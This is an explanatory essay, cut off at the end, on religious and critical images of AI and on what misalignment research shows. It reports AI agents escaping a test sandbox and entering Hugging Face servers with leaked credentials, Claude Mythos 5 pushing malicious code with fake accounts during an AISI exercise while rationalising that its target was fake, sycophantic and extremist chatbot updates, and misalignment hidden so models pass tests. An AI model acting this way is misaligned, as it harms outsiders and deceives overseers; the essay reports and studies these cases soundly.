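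The Pope's Church trains exorcists, so his position doesn't depend on doubting that demons exist. Fike (2026), in *Exorcists Are Concerned People Are Using AI for Devil Worship*, reports that Father Luis Ramirez Almanza planned to discuss AI at an exorcism course in Rome in May and was inviting rabbis and imams. He wanted them to think of AI as a tool in spiritual warfare, which is different from saying that a spirit lives in it.

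First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* seems to give the strongest religious account. It describes ChatGPT as a pattern-completion engine with no mind or soul, and holds that nobody can tell in a given case whether demons are behind it. It cites Augustine on diviners who read animal entrails. The entrails meant nothing, but the diviners saw in them what their vices led them to expect, and demons encouraged the mistake. On this account, the demon acts on the person reading ChatGPT's output, so nothing unusual has to happen inside the computer. The article's practical advice, which an atheist could also follow, is to treat AI as a tool with no claim on our trust.

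Other religious thinkers also deny that any being inhabits AI. In *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Samuel told Christian Daily International that AI has revived an ancient human urge "to play God". The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda thinks AI can help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality" (quoted in Anis, 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*). Conservatives are divided as well. Blaze Media lists whether language models are "corrupting, demonic influences" among the current spiritual questions about AI, while its columnist James Poulos argues in *The backlash against AI reveals it’s a terrible scapegoat* (2026) that Americans have forgotten how they got here.

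### How many believers think so

No pollster appears to have asked people whether AI is literally demonic. The nearest surveys measure worry and trust. Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* found that 57 per cent of practising Christians in the United States and 72 per cent of pastors call AI a threat, but 66 per cent of practising Christians say it is improving their lives. The figures come from online surveys of 1,514 adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025, according to Barna Group's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*.

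Barna Group also found that 48 per cent of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth. They would not do so if they believed AI in general was demonic, so probably only a minority of practising Christians believe this, although more might suspect a spirit in a particular conversation.

Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity* reports that 61 per cent of Protestant churchgoers are concerned about AI's influence on their religion, including 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent of the rest. Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) gives a sample of 1,200 and a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. But churchgoers can worry about AI, such as its use to write sermons, without thinking of demons. In the Barna survey, 83 per cent of practising Christians worried that AI would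 misinterpret scripture.

A poll on whether people literally believe AI is possessed would need careful wording. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150, recently preached that "AI wants to be God". He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he hears more anxiety about AI than about anything else in roughly 50 years of preaching (Higgins, 2026, *AI Has a God Problem*). His sermon connected AI with the end times in the Book of Revelation, but a listener could agree with all of it and still think of AI as a machine built by proud people.

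## The view that the images mislead the public

Critics of describing AI as a child, a monster or a demon often make four complaints together. They say that people who use these images credit software with a mind, lose sight of the companies that make it, advertise it by making it sound powerful, and neglect the harm it already does. These complaints are largely independent. For example, frightening talk could hurt sales and still crowd out news about fraud, and a company could exaggerate what its software can do without anyone believing that the software has a mind. Some of the complaints hold up much better than others.

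### Software with a mind

The first complaint is based on how people read. Bender argues that readers make sense of a text by asking what its particular writer must have been trying to get across, although most people think of reading as extracting a meaning that the writer put into the words. To ask this, readers have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they imagine one just as automatically when the text comes from software.

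Even a simple program can lead people to credit it with understanding. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. A user who typed "You hate me" got back "What makes you think I hate you?", because the program swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation with it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to offer therapy to more people. Weizenbaum had expected that nobody who saw the rules would think the program understood anything.

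Researchers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Calling an AI a "demon" or a "child" similarly assumes an answer about what it is.

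Inie, Zukerman and Bender later sorted such wording into eight categories, including words for thinking, emotion, communication and human roles. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (Glessmer, 2026) lists some of their proposed replacements. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", a model "reflects" bias instead of showing it, and "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation".

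In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, the philosopher Adriana Placani (2024) treats anthropomorphism as a fallacy that can be either a factual error, as in "My car is angry at me", or an unwarranted inference, as in "The robot is friendly because it waved at me". She argues that both distort moral judgements. People who think an AI system is evil will expect it to do more evil, and people who think it is kind will trust it. One of her examples is a study in which health professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, against less than 5 per cent of physicians' answers. This example seems weaker than the others, because the professionals were rating the answers, and an answer can be considerate even if the system that wrote it feels nothing.

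Stories about AI are open to the same objection. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and had told the suspicious worker that it was a person with a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" and argues that tales of AI manipulating people and wanting to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Researchers had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit, and one of them did the browsing for it. The corrected story is less frightening, but the model did come up with the lie about its eyesight, and the lie served the task.

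The wording that Inie, Zukerman and Bender recommend would make that last point hard to express. "The model output a false statement" is accurate, but it would also describe a wrong date in an essay. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended ordinary wording on practical grounds. In his example, cited by Freire and colleagues, people can predict a chess program's next move better by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and people can adopt it without deciding whether the program really wants anything.

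There is also evidence that language models contain more than a list of likely words. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. Freire and colleagues stress that this is a long way from a human mind, since the model learned about the board without ever playing for a reason. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but has no motives or responsibilities of its own.

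The ELIZA effect also can't explain everything that looks like ability. It helps explain why a user feels that a chatbot understands her. But when a language model proves a theorem, other software can check the proof line by line, so whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on a user's impression.

Most experts, like the critics, have doubted that today's systems have experiences. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, taken before ChatGPT's release, in which 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI was conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1 per cent, but the chance for 2034 at 25 per cent. Placani likewise calls it an open question whether AI could develop human qualities.

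The complaint is therefore strong against the images of the demon and the newborn, because malice and innocence both require a mind. It is weaker against Christiano and Hinton's argument, which assumes only a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal. A chess program, for example, plays as if it wanted to trap its opponent's queen, whether or not it wants anything.

DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) argue in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* that all language is fundamentally human, so a system that produces sentences will sound human to some extent even if people describe it more carefully. They add that attempts to define what is human about language can dehumanise some people.

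### Companies out of sight

In 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents in what should have been a sealed environment. The agents got out, found leaked passwords or similar credentials, and used them to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that reporters then wrote about "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", as if describing a prison escape.

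The science writer Philip Ball thinks such language misplaces responsibility. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. An outside agency's report on the incident used office language instead, describing AI "coordinators" and "recruiters" carrying out "workstreams". Nerlich told Ball that nobody in this account framed the corporations as principal investigators, with norms and ethics of their own.

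Brookings says responsibility seems vaguer when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Placani adds that blaming an AI system is futile, since it can't understand blame, and that people who do so may let owners, developers and governments off. Bory similarly objects that the child image makes AI look innocent.

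Bender gives an example from Albania, where the prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. He said he wanted to prevent corruption. Bender argues that choosing a contractor almost certainly takes judgement, and that politicians who hand over the choice are avoiding a duty they were elected to perform. She adds that blame can fall on the wrong person, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car or the technician beside an automated machine. She borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame and so protects the organisation.

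Some of the hidden people are workers rather than executives. Bender cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of the effort in making a machine-learning product goes into preparing data, much of it at very low pay. Shops that Amazon advertised as automatic relied on workers in India to handle payments. Describing AI as a newborn may bring its parents to mind, but it leaves out the thousands of people who labelled pictures and then moved on to another job.

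The best reply is that many of the frightening images include a maker, who is often guilty. Victor Frankenstein deserts his creature, and the man with the pentagram summons the demon. Some images would even make a company's legal position worse. A court that took Hinton's tiger cub seriously would be stricter with a developer than one that thought of AI as a child, because in English law, and generally in American law, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was.

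People who warn of catastrophe also tend to name the companies. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was describing actions by the companies, not by a machine.

An accurate account of the Hugging Face incident also has to include what both OpenAI and the agents did. OpenAI was at fault for leaving an opening, and the agents used it to tamper with the records, which nobody had asked them to do. Ball says the operators could have switched the system off at any time "had they been paying attention". That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it is not very reassuring about the agents. Headlines about rogue AI do seem to leave out the company's part, and the complaint is right about that. Headlines can fix this by naming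 the company, while keeping the verb that describes what the agents did. Whether the wording changes whom readers blame is a question for experiments.

### Fear as advertising

Ball suggests that alarm about AI can become a way of selling it, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who make things nobody else can understand, and that talk of danger flatters those men as much as talk of utopia does.

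Salesmanship in AI dates back to the naming of the field. John McCarthy and three colleagues chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a proposal to fund a summer workshop, partly to set their work apart from Wiener's cybernetics. Sinha reports that President Trump argued at the United Nations in September 2026 for calling the most advanced systems "super intelligence". A paper by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), describes how terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and a human one. A company can benefit from the human meaning and retreat to the technical one when somebody objects.

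Ball believes that Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried, and that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, was also acting in good faith. He does not accuse the people who give such warnings of lying, but he objects that interviewers hardly ever ask where the numbers come from. This objection seems right, and the wide spread in Hinton's estimates supports it.

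If AI companies frightened people as a marketing plan, the plan worked poorly on everyone except investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), published in March, calls the chief executives' message effective for fundraising but scary to consumers. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26 per cent viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI. By September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI labs were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and data centres.

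There is little evidence that talk of extinction attracts even investors. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both, by attracting money and by making people worry about what the money would lead to. They also point out that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually downplayed risks.

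Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Hinton gave up his job at Google and Coxon gave up his at Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build the product, do sell a book, as does Bender. AI executives signed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners who do not share their interests.

The complaint about hype is a reason to be careful with what executives tell investors, but it explains little about Hinton's warnings. It also can't show that a warning is false, since a drug company may exaggerate the strength of a pill that may still be able to kill you.

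### Attention to present harms

Ball's list of real dangers includes fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections. He cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thinks claims about extinction may draw attention away from these dangers, whether or not anybody intends it. Sinha argues that AI is a label for many different technologies, and that talk of a single superhuman creature makes it harder to write suitable laws for each. He recommends the approach of the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who treated privacy as a cluster of distinct protections instead of looking for one definition.

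It is hard to point to a law that went wrong because of a metaphor, although a lending program is certainly easier to regulate if nobody thinks of it as a demon. The technologies are also less separate than they were. Bender describes machine translation, game-playing programs and chatbots as separate systems that salespeople lump together, but one language model can now translate, play chess and write software, so using a single word for it is not just a sales trick.

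Swoboda and colleagues examine the broader argument about distraction one premise at a time. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table gives their main answers.

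| Supposed effect | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose, but ChatGPT explains this better, and the money could also pay for work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent because they were already rich and powerful |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little sign of this. In 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its image generator unacceptable |
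| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity. Someone who begins to worry about extinction may also start to worry about fraud. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede some real trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, helps with discrimination but might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

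This work is useful because it shows how many separate things have to be true for the argument to succeed, but it doesn't settle the matter. Its evidence is a selection of examples, mostly American and mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of its writers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It shows that politicians still pass laws on deepfakes, but they might have passed better ones, or passed them sooner, with fewer meetings about extinction. Experiments can at least test whether an alarming text makes individual readers care less about present harms.

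### The dispute of autumn 2026

These complaints became part of national politics after Coxon resigned on 8 September. The next day, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that people had viewed Coxon's posts 173 million times by late that month, and cites a pollster's finding that AI's importance to the public had grown more in a week than in the previous year. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems.

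On Monday 14 September Trump replied in a series of posts. AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes him as calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy". Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he also asked why AI bosses would ever want anyone to regulate them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Moran's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports that Trump then phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

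Trump's adviser David Sacks had already argued in 2025 that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In Fortune's summary (2025), he claimed that this was a $1 billion plot by billionaires connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much research on AI risk.

Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and to sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, or to political groups that the industry supports. Some of these accounts had accused people who warn about AI of working to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston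 concludes that the accusation applies to the accusers as much as to their targets.

His evidence shows who posted heavily, but it doesn't quite show that anyone coordinated them. He searched for accounts that were already pushing the backlash, and people with similar opinions often post at the same time after a big news story. Some of the heavy posters were commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. He also acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk, but he didn't analyse their posts in the same way.

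Each side therefore says the other serves the AI industry, and both could be partly right, because companies and investors in the industry have different interests. Strict rules might suit OpenAI and Anthropic if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. Having no rules would suit investors who want quick growth, and Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. People can find a financial interest behind almost any position in this dispute, so finding one is a reason to check the argument more carefully, not to dismiss it unchecked.

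Ball and Trump both reject the warnings about monstrous AI but want opposite policies. Ball thinks the dangers AI already poses "require urgent legislation", while Trump thinks the technology needs no guardrail besides himself. A voter who dismisses the warnings as hype still has to decide whether AI needs new laws.

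## How well the images fit machine learning

People who picture AI as a possessed newborn that has to go back are claiming that a new model is like a baby, that something bad has taken it over, and that its makers can still get rid of it. Each claim is partly right, judging by what developers and outside researchers have published about real systems.

### The newborn

Companies rarely publish the full recipe for a commercial model, but researchers who train small ones often do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe models with 6.9 billion weights that went through four stages:

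1. In pre-training, the model learned to predict 500 billion tokens of text from the web. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. In mid-training, it learned from another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, including some multiple-choice questions.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to answer as an assistant from 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them concerned with safety.
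4. In preference training, it learned from 270,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

Large AI companies usually add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check. For example, the model receives a reward when its code passes a test.

The newborn image fits in that a model learns its behaviour, which is also what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that developers grow AI. It is inaccurate in most other respects. A newborn knows very little, whereas even this small model had processed more text than a person could read in 3,000 years without sleeping. Children pick up manners while they learn to talk, but the model learned to behave as an assistant last, from conversations that made up less than 1 per cent of its training text.

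A model also doesn't grow up through experience. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a bad conversation doesn't change it unless the company later trains on the record. The next version is a new product that somebody decided to build. The tiger cub in Hinton's analogy will become a tiger whether or not its owner does anything, but a language model becomes more powerful only if people train it further, give it more tools or computing power, or replace it with a stronger one.

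Developers can also do things to a model that nobody could do to a child. Tice and colleagues made four versions of theirs that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, and a company can edit a model's weights directly. A model also has no guardian whose main job is to look after its interests. The company that trains it also tests it, sells it and decides when to retire it.

### Possession

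A model's character can change abruptly, whether or not the critics are right that software has no mind to take over. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. "Misalignment" means behaviour that departs from what people intended, and this kind is called "emergent" because it spreads far beyond anything in the training examples.

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples contained no threats or insults, but the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for getting rid of humanity.

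*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. What the examples implied about the assistant seems to have mattered too, since someone who adds security holes to a stranger's program without telling them is probably not a good person.

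Researchers at OpenAI then examined the model's internal workings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that training on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as training on bad code. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

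Wang and colleagues used a second program to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns, called features. They picked out the features that had become more active after the bad training, then turned them up or down. Turning up a feature they named the "toxic persona" made a normal GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the corrupted models. After OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the working that some of them wrote out before answering.

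This resembles possession in two ways. A different character starts speaking through a familiar assistant, and a small amount of training can drive it out. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure code. But the character did not come from outside. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four smaller models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and using power to do harm. The villain was apparently one of many characters the models had already learned to imitate, and the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment made it more prominent.

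The change is also less complete than the word "possessed" suggests. Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, even on questions that researchers had chosen to bring out bad behaviour.

Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Domingues and colleagues list three competing explanations: a hidden persona, the intent that the examples imply, and properties of the training process itself. They also complain that most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer, and that the results depend on which AI model grades the answers. When they tested eight models on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in different ways. The image of one demon behind all the cases fits this result poorly.

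One finding does fit the suspicion that correction only teaches a possessed AI to hide. Some attempts to remove emergent misalignment conceal it instead, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. The model need not be plotting for this to happen.

A company can change a chatbot's character without changing its weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code and instructions around the model. The instructions were not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which came from extremists. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause, and it removed the instructions.

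This is xAI's account of its own failure, but it is plausible because chatbots tend to go along with the text they receive. It also makes Grok's case different from Tay's. Microsoft could blame a coordinated attack by users, but xAI had itself told Grok to copy the tone of the people around it.

In both cases, people traced the sudden change to a human decision, about training examples in one and instructions in the other, but only after the change had appeared. Wang and colleagues call emergent misalignment surprising, and xAI presumably did not expect its edits to make its chatbot talk like a Nazi. People who believe the AI is possessed are wrong about the cause, but they are right that its makers can be as surprised as everyone else.

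### Sending it back

If a model's weights are only on a company's own computers, the company can easily withdraw it and restore an earlier version, which parents can't do with a baby. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users absurdly, praising terrible business ideas and encouraging dangerous decisions. Three days later the company began to restore the previous version.

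OpenAI's explanation resembles a common criticism of indulgent parents. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people like agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements looked good.

Withdrawing a model can still be hard for reasons that aren't technical. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users who had grown fond of the old model protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The adults in the stories agree that they must get rid of the baby, but many GPT-4o users wanted to keep the model.

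A company has less control over a model that people can download. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to copy. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it could not delete the copies on private computers. Several companies now publish their weights on purpose, which lets other people study and adapt the models without the company's permission. But if the company later finds a dangerous fault, it can't repair the copies people already have.

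Safeguards can disappear in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined protein models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes the filtering as effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone who has the weights may be able to train the model further and restore what the developers left out.

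AISI also found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Withdrawing a closed model because of its hacking skills may therefore delay public access to similar skills by only a few months. The image of adults who look at the baby and then decide puts the decision too late for a downloadable model, because any decision to withhold it has to come before release.

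### The attack on a software project

The incident that Christiano mentioned in Toronto is the best test so far of the warnings. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The model targeted a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

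Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the problem after its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious. Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes it as overreach and dishonesty.

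During the attack, the model's written reasoning treated the maintainer as a simulated character. If the model was honestly mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. On long tasks, the software periodically condenses the model's work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person on the real internet.

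With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. But when they stopped the task and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

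Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. It often cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent of its answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they acknowledge this is hard to establish.

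A good deal of this supports the warners. They say that developers can't choose a system's aims precisely, and Anthropic certainly did not aim for this. The gap between answers and actions also bears out the point of the shoggoth's mask, that polite and sensible replies are weak evidence of what a system will do. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour itself and found it roughly comparable to an earlier one, Opus 4.8, while noting that it was sometimes reckless in pursuit of a user's goal. In AISI's later simulations of 100 different hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, against 8 per cent for Opus 4.8. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of working space before the end, so its figure may be too low.)

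The incident gives much less support to the image of the demon. Järviniemi and colleagues report no hatred of the maintainer and no attempt by the model to gain power for its own sake. The model behaved more like M3GAN, the robot that follows an instruction much too far, than like anything in *The Omen*. People had also turned off the safeguards and given the model internet access, and they were able to stop the attack. The biggest claim made by those who warn about AI is about systems that people can't stop, so an attack that AISI discovered and ended can't test it.

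Newer models did better in the simulations. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may behave well when they detect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

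People who think of AI as possessed always suspect that its good behaviour is an act. Here the suspicion is reasonable, because researchers have measured something that would explain such an act, and AISI may be able to test whether it is one. The institute is trying to make its simulations more realistic, and if the newer models still behave well when they see no sign of a test, there will be less reason to suspect them.

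### Stories as training data

The stories people tell about AI are part of the text language models are trained on. If most AI characters in that text are treacherous, a model writing as "an AI assistant" might predict treachery and so produce it. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they trained their four models to test whether it happens.

The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9 per cent of the pre-training data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus many documents written by other AI models. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots. In the third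 model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the fourth's they behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers kept another 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before the models were trained as assistants.

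| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that models are trained on seems to affect how they behave, but frightening text had the smallest effect of the three changes. It raised the misaligned share by six percentage points on the questions it covered and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so the third model's answers seem closer to random than consistently misaligned. Documents about good AI had a much larger effect, and they often described an AI system that considers the bad option and turns it down.

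The results changed again after the models were trained as assistants. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about good AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. But they also found that some ways of adding the documents about bad AI left a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

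Vetter and colleagues' study supports a similar conclusion. Fine-tuning models on the web documents they had found about villains did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. Stories about villains seem to influence a model less than examples of an assistant answering like a villain.

Both studies used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and choosing between two written options is very different from attacking a software project. Tice and colleagues also filtered out fiction, news and technical writing on AI safety together, so their results can't show how much of the 14-point difference between the first two models comes from fictional AIs like HAL and how much from researchers' own warnings about AI.

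## How common the images are in the news and in people's minds

Readers could think of AI as a clever search engine even if newspapers often portrayed it as a monster, so researchers study the news and the public separately. They study news coverage mostly through content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting what texts contain. They use surveys to study the public, including one that asked thousands of Americans for their own metaphor for AI.

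### How to count what the news contains

A content analysis begins with a sample, often every article in certain newspapers that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", or a random selection of those articles. The researchers then write a coding scheme, a list of questions to answer about each article, such as whether it mentions a risk and which one. Several coders independently code some of the same articles, and the researchers calculate how much they agree, usually correcting for agreement by chance. A score of 1 means they always agree. If the score is low, the categories are probably too vague for the counts to mean much.

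In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) followed this procedure with five newspapers. They found 2,485 articles from January 2009 to September 2018, well over half of them in the *New York Times*, and sampled 399, keeping each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. Three graduate students tested the scheme on 40 articles and reached an average agreement of 0.8, which is good enough for most purposes.

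Content analyses don't show whether an article is true or whether readers believed it. The bigger problem here is that they count only what their coding schemes cover, and most schemes cover subjects and tone but seldom metaphors. Some include a category called "Frankenstein's monster", but coders use it for any article about a technology escaping control, even one that never mentions Frankenstein. A content analysis can therefore show how often journalists present AI as dangerous, but usually not how often they call it a demon or a newborn.

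### The early counts

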